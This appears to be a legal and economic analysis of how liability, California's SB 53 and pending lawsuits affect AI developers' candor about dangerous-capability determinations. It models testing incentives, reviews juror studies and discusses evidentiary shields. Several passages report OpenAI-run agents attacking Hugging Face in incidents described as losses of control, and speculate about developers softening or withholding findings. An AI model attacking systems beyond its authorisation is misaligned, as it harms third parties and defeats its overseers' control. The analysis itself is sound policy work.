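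The leading California case on companies that sell a dangerous product is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). Ten cities and counties sued paint makers over lead paint in older homes, because its dust and flakes poison children who swallow them. The companies, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted the paint for interior use decades earlier. The Court of Appeal required the governments to show that the companies did so while actually knowing of the hazard. Proof that the companies had made and sold lead paint or failed to warn about it was not enough.

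The court found enough evidence that the companies knew of the hazard, including inferences from what doctors and the lead industry's trade association were reporting at the time. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard. The Court of Appeal limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million.

A threshold determination could provide the kind of evidence that the governments in *ConAgra* had to assemble from decades-old documents. Suppose a city sues M's company after a series of attacks on local hospitals. The signed High finding shows that the company's leaders actually knew M could help attackers, and when they knew it. The city would still have to prove that the company promoted M in a way that created the hazard. Advertising M's ability to break into systems to anonymous customers might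 meet that requirement, but selling M to vetted security firms probably would not.

The wording of a determination matters more here than in a negligence case, where hedged wording does little to help the company. If the city must prove actual knowledge, M's company can argue that it knew only that M might have the dangerous ability. The city would answer that the company knew of a serious risk and sold M anyway. No court has decided whether knowing that a model might have such an ability is enough. The paint makers' case does not settle the question, because by then nobody disputed that lead was poisonous.

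*ConAgra* may not set the test for OpenAI, though. The paint makers sold a product that other people put on walls, whereas OpenAI ran the agents itself. California courts can find a nuisance where a defendant's own careless activity harms the public, even if the defendant lacked actual knowledge. The state says OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Ignoring them would mean OpenAI had actual knowledge, but if it only missed them, the state needs the judge to accept that carelessness is enough. OpenAI will therefore want the judge to apply *ConAgra*, and its claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face will be central to its defense.

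### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them. The groups want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any model more capable than their best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

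Nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta bring only one claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They argue that the companies violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing nuisances and protecting computers from intruders.

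The plaintiffs quote the defendants' own statements to prove the danger. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". After listing these predictions, the plaintiffs write that the defendants "are not wrong".

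The quotations are effective rhetoric, and a company would look odd telling a judge that its own chief executive was exaggerating. But they have serious weaknesses as evidence. A company's statements count as admissions only against that company, so Amodei's estimate proves nothing about what Meta knew. Most of the quotations are predictions about the technology, some more than ten years old. A judge deciding whether to freeze development would need evidence that a particular company's next model is dangerous under the controls the company plans to use.

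Threshold determinations come closer to providing that evidence. OpenAI's finding that Astra reached Critical is based on tests and concerns one existing model and one ability. But it would not justify the whole order, because the plaintiffs want to stop every more capable model, including one that is better at chemistry homework and no better at hacking. An order that required a company to keep the promises in its framework before building on a Critical model would fit the evidence much better.

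The plaintiffs also rely on a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not establish that the developer knew of the danger or caused the harm, so the plaintiffs must still prove whatever their claims require.

### Using SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law

The UCL bans any "unlawful" business practice, and California courts read this as letting a plaintiff base a UCL claim on violations of other laws. A company that breaks a labor, environmental or safety statute in the course of business can therefore also break the UCL. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyers also represent the four nonprofits, uses this method in its own suit against OpenAI. The suit combines a UCL claim with an allegation that the agents violated California's law against unauthorized computer access.

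Nonprofits could try to borrow SB 53 in the same way. If M's company released M without the filter its framework promised, it violated SB 53. A group could plead that violation as an unlawful practice under the UCL and ask a judge to order the company to finish the filter before selling M.

M's company would object that only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), where a private company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The criminal law the chain allegedly broke gave private companies no right to sue, but the court let the UCL claim proceed. The wording of SB 53 also favors the nonprofits, because it reserves the penalties to the Attorney General but does not forbid other suits, and it preserves other legal remedies. By contrast, the California Consumer Privacy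 Act expressly bars private suits under other laws based on violations of it.

The best authority for M's company is a line of insurance cases. The court ruled that private plaintiffs could not sue under the state's insurance-practices statute, and later held that they could not avoid that ruling by relabeling the same claim as unfair competition. The company would argue that the Legislature similarly wanted one public official to decide when to enforce a new and technical law. The nonprofits seem more likely to win this point, because the Legislature knew how to write an express bar and did not, though the company's argument is reasonable. The nonprofits' claims would still be subject to SB 53's limits, including its exemption for honest and reasonable statements.

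The harder obstacle is standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, a private UCL plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. In 2023, the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The four nonprofits similarly say the companies' conduct forced them to take resources from other work, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count. For a claim based on SB 53, the nonprofits would also have to connect the spending to a particular false statement or broken promise, rather than to their general concern about AI.

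The hospital would have standing because it paid to rebuild its network, but it would gain little from suing. A private plaintiff under the UCL can obtain a court order and the return of its own money, but not compensation or penalties. The hospital never paid M's company anything, so there is nothing to return. A customer who bought M because of a false system card might get a refund.

The nonprofits' policy argument is weaker than a UCL claim based on a violation of another law. SB 53 promotes the safe development of frontier AI, but it does so through disclosure and leaves developers free to build more capable models. The companies can argue that the Legislature considered the subject and chose not to stop them. The plaintiffs can answer that choosing not to ban something is different from permitting it, a distinction the California Supreme Court has drawn in UCL cases. A judge might still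 refuse to freeze a whole industry, reasoning that lawmakers should make that decision.

### How the penalties add up

Only government lawyers can collect civil penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation.

One way to count violations is by incident. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. Another way is to count people. If the state proved that OpenAI made one misleading assurance about its testing, and that 100,000 Californians (a hypothetical figure) relied on or received it, the maximum would be $250 million, at $2,500 per person.

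| Method of counting | UCL, one defendant | UCL, both named defendants | SB 53 maximum on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 incidents | $200,000 | $400,000 | $80 million, if each incident broke the framework |
| One misleading statement that reached 100,000 people | $250 million | $500 million | $1 million, because SB 53 penalizes the statement |

The UCL does not define a violation, so judges decide what to count in each case. In a suit over surgical mesh implants, a California judge counted each misleading communication as a violation and imposed $1,250 for each, and in 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. That approach suits OpenAI's assurances about its laboratories less well, because people buying ChatGPT subscriptions may never have read them, whereas mesh brochures went to doctors and patients deciding about surgery.

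Judges also set the amount per violation, up to the maximum. They consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and how much money the defendant has. A determination can affect the total even if the state did not need it to prove the violation. If OpenAI had recorded before 11 July that a model in the test was High, and had then skipped a safeguard its framework required, the state would ask for the full $2,500. Evidence that OpenAI had added protections after each finding would support a lower penalty.

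### Other cases and the state of the litigation

Other governments are asking for similar orders. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by an outside party. That motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Eight states that sued in October over ChatGPT conversations also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

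Florida's motion may produce the first ruling on what evidence justifies restricting AI development. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order usually considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm would follow without the order. A current finding that a model is Critical would be directly relevant to the harm. OpenAI's pause would support its argument that no order is needed, but the pause gives a court limited reassurance because OpenAI can end it at any time.

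By late November 2026, neither San Francisco case had a reported ruling or motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports that no defendant had answered the nonprofits' suit as of 13 November. The latest news of the state's case was Bonta's weekly newsletter of 22 November, in which he accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. To prove that, he will need documents showing that OpenAI saw the red flags before the attack.

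## Does the exposure discourage candor or encourage precaution?

California's lawyers are looking for documents in which OpenAI recorded a danger before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Other developers can respond to that search before anyone sues them. They might learn and record less about their models, or they might declare early that a model has crossed a threshold and add safeguards before anyone demands them.

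A signed determination can help plaintiffs prove what the company knew and win punitive damages, which gives developers a reason to stay silent. A developer that wants to avoid this can skip the test, run it without writing down the result, or write the result down and say little in public.

Developers have a reason to take precautions because avoiding or denying a finding also carries legal risk. A company that refuses an inexpensive test may be negligent, and one that denies a finding may owe a penalty under SB 53. If it treats a doubtful model as dangerous and adds safeguards, it loses some sales but can show a jury a record of care. The same company might become both more cautious and less candid, announcing precautions in public while its lawyers discourage engineers from writing emails.

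### A model of the decision to test

Suppose M's company has not yet tested M. As in the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that M is dangerous. If it is, there is a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss, and a $20 million safeguard would reduce that chance to 1%. A $5 million test would always show correctly whether M is dangerous. Suppose also that the company pays for every loss M causes, and that if a loss occurs after the company has recorded a finding, jurors add a "knowledge penalty" of $1 billion in punitive damages.

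If the company doesn't test, it won't buy the safeguard either, because a 20% chance of danger doesn't justify the price. The company's expected cost is then 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $10 million.

If the company tests M, it pays $5 million upfront. In the 20% of cases where M turns out to be dangerous, it also pays $20 million for the safeguard and still faces a 1% chance of paying $2 billion, an expected cost of another $20 million. A 20% chance of that $40 million adds $8 million, so testing and acting on the result has an expected cost of $13 million, which is $3 million more than not testing.

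| Legal rule | No test | Test, and add the safeguard if M is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion penalty for documented knowledge | $10 million | $13 million |
| No knowledge penalty | $10 million | $11 million |
| Knowledge penalty, plus $1 billion for failing to look | $20 million | $13 million |

Removing the knowledge penalty would not make the company run this test, because the test costs more than its result is worth. As in the earlier example, the result is worth $4 million to the company without the penalty and only $2 million with it. The penalty therefore does harm when a test costs between $2 million and $4 million, because the company skips a test that is worth running.

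A penalty for failing to test reverses the result, but $1 billion is more than is needed. A penalty of about $300 million would make the two choices equal. At $1 billion, the company would pay up to $12 million for a test that saves $4 million.

That could still be the right outcome if the company would otherwise pay for only part of the harm. Some patients never sue, and a large enough disaster would exceed the company's assets. If the true loss were $2 billion and courts awarded only half of it as compensation, the test would be worth $12 million to society. The company would then have exactly the right incentive only if it faced both penalties.

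The company can also buy the safeguard without testing, which is roughly what a precautionary determination involves. At a 20% chance of danger, this costs $22 million and isn't worthwhile, but it becomes more attractive as the company's estimate of that chance rises.

| Chance that M is dangerous | No test, no safeguard | Test, then act on the result | Safeguard without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
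| 20% | $10 million | $13 million | $22 million |
| 40% | $20 million | $21 million | $24 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| 60% | $30 million | $29 million | $26 million |
| 80% | $40 million | $37 million | $28 million |

With the knowledge penalty in place, testing is never the cheapest choice. If the chance that M is dangerous is below 50%, the company does best to skip both the test and the safeguard. Above 50%, it does best to add the safeguard without testing. Without the penalty, testing would be cheapest whenever the chance of danger was between 25% and 75%. The penalty can therefore lead to either silence or precaution, depending on how worried the company already is, and in both cases nobody finds out what M can do.

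### How much the assumptions matter

Under the model's assumptions, a precaution does not count as knowledge. But a plaintiff can use a precautionary determination as a warning almost as effectively as it can use a finding, as explained in the discussion of hedged wording. If jurors added $500 million after a precaution, testing would again be the cheapest choice, but only when the chance of danger was between 50% and 60%.

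Harm does not always lead to liability, either. The hospital may never learn that the criminal used M, or may be unable to prove that M made a difference. If victims could recover only half the time, not testing would cost the company $5 million, while testing and acting on the result would cost $11 million. The advantage of not testing would double to $6 million, and it would grow further if the finding made the hospital's case easier to prove.

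The assumption that most favors silence is that jurors punish a company for knowing about a danger even when it responded properly. The law does not tell jurors to do this, and a company that bought the safeguard has a good answer to a charge of conscious disregard. If jurors followed the law, that company would face the $11 million in the table. Only a company that tested M, found it dangerous and did nothing would face a knowledge penalty, and it would expect to pay $25 million. The threat of that penalty would push a company to act on its findings without discouraging it from making them.

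The model also leaves out the test's other effects. A High finding may delay a release worth far more than $20 million, or it may attract customers who want a model that is good at finding security flaws. If the company promised in its framework to test M, skipping the test violates SB 53, but the maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to close a $3 million gap. The promise probably matters more than the penalty because outsiders will notice if the system card has no test results.

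### The economics of finding out

Economists have studied the general problem since at least the early 1990s. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared liability rules by whether they lead a company to learn about the risks it creates. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he showed that strict liability leads companies to learn the right amount. A company that pays for all the harm it causes, whatever it knew, benefits from information exactly as much as society does. In the example, strict liability without a knowledge penalty leads M's company to correctly skip the $5 million test and correctly run a $3 million one.

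Under negligence, Shavell found that a company's incentive to test depends on whether courts ask if it should have tested. Suppose the test for M costs $3 million. If a court asks only whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, a company that didn't test owes nothing, because skipping the safeguard was reasonable at a 20% chance of danger. Testing would cost it $7 million on average, including the safeguard it would have to buy if the test showed danger, so it doesn't test. If the court also asks whether the company should have tested, a company that didn't test would be negligent and could expect to pay $10 million on average, so it tests. A careful plaintiff's lawyer will therefore argue that the company should have tested M as well as installed the safeguard.

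Negligence liability can also lead companies to learn too much about risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Louis Kaplow and Shavell reached this conclusion in another 1992 paper. Kaplow and Shavell reasoned that a company that learns about a risk and then takes proper care is not liable for harm that still occurs. If a court held a company that had not tested M to the standard of one that knew M was dangerous, the test would save the company up to $6 million, $2 million more than it would save society.

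Insurance complicates this. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may prefer not to have information even when it is free. Suppose M's company could insure itself fully for $10 million before testing. After a test, it would face a 20% chance of $30 million in costs, for the safeguard and a higher premium, and an 80% chance of no cost. Testing first would be cheaper on average, at $6 million, but a cautious company might pay the extra $4 million for certainty. The largest developers can easily absorb $30 million, so the effect is probably weak for them. It could be stronger for a small developer, or for a catastrophe large enough to threaten the company.

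### Whether disclosure rules discourage testing

SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their findings, which raises a separate worry. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good news and keep quiet about bad news. Buyers suspect the quiet companies, but they can't tell which ones are hiding bad news and which ones never looked.

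A hypothetical example shows how mandatory disclosure can discourage testing. Suppose a company earns $100 million if buyers know its product is safe, $20 million if they know it is dangerous, and $50 million if nobody knows and both are equally likely. If the company must disclose what it learns, testing raises its average earnings from $50 million to $60 million, so a test is worth $10 million to it. If it may keep quiet, buyers become a little suspicious of silence, and a silent company earns perhaps $45 million. Testing then gives it an even chance of earning $100 million or $45 million, an average of $72.5 million, compared with $45 million without testing, so a test is worth $27.5 million. The company would therefore run a $15 million test if disclosure were voluntary but not if it were mandatory.

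Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Buyers learn more of what companies know when disclosure is mandatory, but companies learn more about the risks when it is voluntary. The result is the same under negligence, because companies in their model take proper care and never have to pay damages. The choice of disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, since buyers who can count on compensation don't need to know the risk.

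The argument applies only partly to frontier AI. It assumes that buyers bear the harm, so bad news lowers demand. But the hospital never bought M, and M's customers may not care much about harm to other people. A finding that M is very good at hacking may even raise sales to security companies. Developers therefore have less reason to hide a High finding from customers than a carmaker has for hiding a faulty fuel tank, though they may have more reason to hide it from regulators and courts.

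A large developer would also find it harder to pass as uninformed. Its framework lists the abilities it promises to test for, so a system card with no cybersecurity result would look strange. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. As an example of imperfect control, they cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so companies may keep running the tests they have promised and avoid promising new ones.

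*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) finds two advantages in encouraging violators to report themselves. The authorities save money because they do not have to detect people who come forward, and those people avoid the risk of an uncertain penalty. If a violator has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, it should be willing to confess in exchange for a certain fine of slightly less than $100,000, and deterrence hardly changes.

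A developer that publishes its finding that a model is High can't get a reduced fine in return, because having such a model is not a violation. It gives up the chance of staying undetected and still faces an uncertain number of private suits.

### How jurors treat companies that analyze risks

Whether the knowledge penalty exists depends largely on jurors. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested for it with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read about an accident caused by a car's electrical system. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the design for $40 million, or $400 per car, but did not. A court had already awarded the victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Respondents read standard jury instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much.

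Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done before the accident. A follow-up study with 206 people added two more accounts. The figures come from Viscusi's later summary of both studies.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought there might be some risk but not a significant one | 85% | $1 million |
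| Weighed cost against lives, at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Weighed cost against lives, at the regulator's $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did the analysis and the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Did the analysis and explained how similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

Companies that analyzed the risk paid more, and the one that valued lives most highly paid the most. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's own figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. His original abstract also reports that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but the later summary reports larger awards at about the same frequency. The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect on the size of awards than on their frequency.

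This supports the fear of a knowledge penalty, but six in seven respondents also wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis, and their median award was more than the family's compensation. In the model, a penalty for ignorance equal to less than a third of the compensation was enough to make M's company test.

The study is also an imperfect comparison for a threshold determination. Every company in it left the design unchanged, so the results do not show how jurors would treat a developer that found a danger and added safeguards. The closest match is the company that ignored its engineer's analysis, which resembles a developer that overruled an objection from a member of its safety group. The price put on a human life seems to have angered jurors most, and a threshold determination contains no such price.

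Survey answers also don't reproduce a trial, where jurors hear both sides for days or weeks and have to persuade each other. Neil Vidmar of Duke Law School criticized a 2002 book on punitive damages, to which Viscusi contributed, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, whose subtitle includes "Avoidance, Error and Overreaching." Judges may also correct some of the problem. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors did and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

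Real verdicts show the same pattern at larger scale. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* describes a 1999 Los Angeles jury that awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) over a car fire, partly because the company had compared the cost of a design change with the injuries it would prevent. In another case, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Fixing the latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion and an appeals court threw out the Chrysler one, but corporate lawyers are likely to remember the original awards.

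### How companies have responded

GM's behavior afterwards is the most vivid evidence that companies respond to the exposure by saying less. According to Viscusi, GM told staff to avoid "judgment words" in reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "failure" and even "safety". A longer list of banned terms included "deathtrap", "Titanic" and "you're toast". GM also told drivers of company cars that "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" was an unhelpful comment.

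GM sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and stop the airbags from working. GM officials classified the defect as a "convenience" issue. The company estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, and it did not report the defect to regulators until 2014, although the law gave it five days. GM attributed thirteen deaths to the switch, but the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted fifty death claims by January 2015. Preventing even thirteen deaths would have been worth $118 million at the Department of Transportation's figure of $9.1 million per life, more than the estimated cost of the recall.

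Viscusi thinks that fear of lawsuits helped cause this culture, because plaintiffs had used GM's earlier detailed risk analyses in court. He concedes that nobody has established the connection. The case does show that a ban on alarming words can distort a company's own judgment. A developer whose testers are forbidden to write "dangerous" could also come to treat a serious finding as minor, which would be a worse form of the softened-wording problem.

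Environmental law offers a better test of whether leniency helps. Since the mid-1990s, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of its penalties for companies that discover a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. In a 2004 study of the program, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the government had recently taken enforcement action against them or if the law gave them immunity for what they reported.

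Companies respond to legal protection, but they also respond to being watched, and they tend to volunteer minor problems. A finding that an AI model has reached Critical is about as serious as a disclosure can be. A factory can also simply fix a leaking pipe, whereas the capability behind a determination is often part of what the developer sells. The program is therefore weak evidence that leniency alone would lead developers to disclose their most serious findings.

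Meta is a closer comparison because its own researchers study whether its products harm people. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave the press internal research that included findings on Instagram and teenage girls' body image, and plaintiffs have relied on such research since. Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had later interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected the accusation and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of its business since the start of 2022.

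In a separate case, a judge in Washington, D.C., reviewed some of the underlying messages and ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold them. She found evidence suggesting that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings on harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. The ruling supports the view that exposure can make a company restrict its own research, though it did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. It also shows that restricting research can backfire, since the messages about suppressing the findings became evidence.

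No law or published policy obliged Meta to study body image and publish the answer, so it could reduce that research without breaking a promise. But a developer that drops a test listed in its framework leaves a gap that outsiders can see. The Meta comparison is therefore most worrying for questions that frameworks do not cover, such as whether chatbots encourage delusions.

### The warning about SB 53

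Soon after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a reader of the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Even with an exemption for honest and reasonable statements, the reader thought saying nothing in interviews or blog posts would be "probably even safer". The reader expected the problem to be worst for statements that go against prevailing opinion, and compared it to public discussion of COVID-19.

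The post's author answered that developers cannot stay silent, because the law requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments. The reader accepted that this limits the damage but pointed out that nobody has to speak on podcasts or in blog posts. Another commenter thought companies already had enough reasons to avoid the subject.

Legal exposure does give developers a reason to stay quiet, and the mandatory reports do not remove it. Developers' behavior partly shows how strong that reason is. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra a day after its internal conclusion and weeks before releasing the model. It had no evident duty to speak so early, and a company frightened of the ban would have waited for the system card. This doesn't show what other executives have chosen to withhold, but it is hard to reconcile with developers generally avoiding the subject.

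### What the AI record shows

In 2025 and 2026, the largest developers kept publishing determinations, many of them precautionary, such as those for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. This looks at first like the right-hand column of the model, where a worried company adopts the safeguard without deciding whether its AI system crossed the threshold.

Legal exposure is only one possible reason, though. Anthropic's policy arguably obliged it to apply safeguards to Opus 4 when in doubt, so it may simply have been keeping its promise. Safety is also part of how these companies present themselves to customers, employees and governments, and being the first to reach High in cybersecurity advertises a model's ability as much as its danger. In Astra's case, the test results are enough to explain the determination.

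The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent also came too early for SB 53 to have played a part. They were made in May and July 2025, before the Act was signed and well before it took effect. Liability could still have played a part, because ordinary negligence law already applied to both companies.

The Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex may discourage precaution, because it would have been much harder to make if OpenAI had recorded that the model was not High. A developer reading about the dispute could conclude that it should make its precautions complete, or that it should avoid using the label until it has to. Avoiding the label takes less effort, and the only visible sign would be a delay in applying it.

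OpenAI's conduct after the July attack is mixed evidence on whether legal exposure discourages candor. It told the public about Astra four days after fifteen state attorneys general asked it to preserve evidence, so it became more open about a new danger just as its legal exposure grew. But California alleges that it withheld details of past incidents, while OpenAI points to the reports it has published. A company could reasonably see little legal risk in early warnings about a future product, since they help it show care, and much more in details of a past failure. The warnings may also have added less legal risk than they seem to, because OpenAI already had to preserve the internal test results, which its opponents could find.

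There are also signs of a less visible change in how developers investigate. Anthropic has said it may spend less time on the threshold question once protections are in place, which is consistent with what the model predicts for a company that thinks the danger is more likely than not. The answer would no longer change what customers get, but it would still be useful to everyone else, because it might show that the protections are unnecessary or that the AI is approaching the next level and needs more of them.

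Developers have also reworded thresholds and dropped commitments since 2025, but they gave reasons other than legal exposure, and competition could explain these changes as easily as fear of lawsuits.

Based on this record, legal exposure has probably not stopped the large developers from testing for the dangers they promised to test for. It is more likely to affect the tests that no framework requires, the words engineers use with each other, and how long a company takes to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. These effects are hard to see from outside, and the public record overrepresents companies that chose to publish. Smaller developers, which SB 53 does not require to have a framework, could be testing much less without anyone noticing.

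The lawsuits may provide better evidence than any survey of system cards. If California obtains OpenAI's files, they could show whether anyone canceled a test, moved a discussion to a phone call, or asked for milder wording after a lawyer read the draft. They could also show that staff recorded their findings and the company published them.

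## Legal designs that would protect candid determinations

Lawmakers regulating other industries have also worried that legal exposure makes people less candid about danger. In response, they have declared that a safety report is not an admission, kept reports out of lawsuits, shielded companies that meet certain conditions, and penalized companies that fail to look for dangers.

SB 53 provides little of this protection. Its good-faith exemption covers only the state's penalty for false statements. The text in AGORA has no clause declaring that an assessment is not an admission, and it does not bar using one in a lawsuit. If M's company records that M reached High, the hospital can use that record as it would any other company document.

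### Reports that are not admissions

American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they receive information suggesting that a product may be dangerously defective. Under 16 CFR 1115.12, they should report before they are certain, but they "need not admit, or may specifically deny" that the information supports the conclusion that the product is dangerously defective. Similarly, under 21 CFR 803.16, a medical-device maker that reports a patient's death to the Food and Drug Administration may deny that the report is an admission that its device caused the death.

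These rules suit reports that companies have to make early. A toy maker with three complaints about a loose part does not yet know whether the toy is defective, and it will report sooner if nobody can later call the report a confession. Neither rule requires a court to exclude the report, so a plaintiff can still argue that it shows the company had been warned.

If California added such a clause to SB 53, the hospital would lose very little. It could no longer argue that M's company conceded foreseeability by publishing an assessment, but that argument was already weak. It could still use the system card, the safety group's memo and the evaluator's report to show what the company knew. The company would also gain little in court, since it can already contradict its own determination in front of a jury. The clause might have more effect inside the company, where a lawyer would have less reason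 to ask testers for milder wording.

A non-admission clause would be most useful for incident reports. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and lets it amend the report later. One type of critical safety incident is harm caused by a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a "foreseeable" risk. A developer that reports this type of incident therefore arguably concedes foreseeability before it has finished investigating, so a cautious lawyer might advise it that the incident does not qualify. The clause would remove that reason not to report and leave victims almost no worse off.

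### Keeping the document out of court

Highway law goes further. To receive certain federal money, states had to survey their roads for dangerous places, and they worried that crash victims would use the surveys against them. Congress responded in 1987 with 23 U.S.C. 409, which bars plaintiffs in damages suits from obtaining or introducing reports and data that officials compiled or collected to identify hazards under the federal programs.

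The U.S. Supreme Court explained the limits of this protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State in July 1996. The county's first request for federal money to make the intersection safer had been refused, and its second was approved three weeks after she died. Guillen wanted the records of earlier accidents there. The Court held that the law protects records an agency gathered for the federal program, but not records that another agency made for its own reasons and still holds. A plaintiff can therefore get accident reports from a sheriff who wrote them for law enforcement, but not the copies that the public works department collected to support its application.

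The Court reasoned that Congress did not mean to leave crash victims worse off than if the program had never existed. It also accepted that Congress could reasonably expect the protection to produce more candid discussion of dangerous roads, but it did not require proof that this had happened.

Aviation law similarly bars the use of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a suit for damages over the accident (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)). The Board investigates independently of the airline, so the rule mostly stops the Board's opinion about the cause from deciding private lawsuits. Plaintiffs can still use the factual reports of the Board's investigators and hire their own experts to examine the wreckage.

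In both systems, the law protects the document but not the facts it describes. Guillen could photograph the intersection, measure how far drivers could see and question witnesses to earlier crashes. The hospital's expert could likewise test M again if the company had kept that version and the judge ordered access. The company's logs would still show what the criminal asked for and what M gave him. A sales presentation promoting M's hacking scores would remain available, since nobody wrote it to assess a danger. The engineer's message that the filter "misses half of what I throw at it" would probably remain available too, unless the law covered everything said during an assessment.

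The hospital would have much more trouble proving what the company knew. Crash victims can still examine the intersection, but the main evidence that M's leaders understood the danger before release is the memo telling them about it. If a use restriction kept that memo out of court, the hospital could still claim negligence by arguing that the company should have known of the danger, but it would have little chance of winning punitive damages.

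A legislature could reduce this cost in several ways:

- It could apply the bar only to private suits for damages, so that the Attorney General could still compare a company's file with its public statements. Without that access, the state could hardly enforce SB 53.
- It could lift the bar for dishonest reports. Federal law already keeps reports that hospitals make about faulty medical devices out of private lawsuits, unless whoever made the report knew it contained false information.
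- It could protect only tests that go beyond what the framework promises, since those are the tests a nervous company is most likely to drop.

The last option has a flaw because developers write their own frameworks. M's company could promise fewer tests, keep running the others voluntarily and gain protection for those results. To prevent this, the legislature would have to set a minimum list of tests whose results never qualify for protection.

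A California statute also would not bind courts in other states, such as Florida, which is already suing OpenAI. In *Guillen*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could impose its highway rule on state courts, so a use restriction that developers could rely on nationwide would probably have to come from Congress.

### Safe harbors from liability

A safe harbor protects the company itself instead of a document. Lawmakers have proposed several for AI developers, with very different conditions.

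An early version of California's SB 813 would have protected candid determinations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyzed the March 2025 version, under which the Attorney General would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. If one of them had certified M before the attack, the company would have had a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The hospital would have lost its case even if the memo proved that the company had released M with an unfinished filter.

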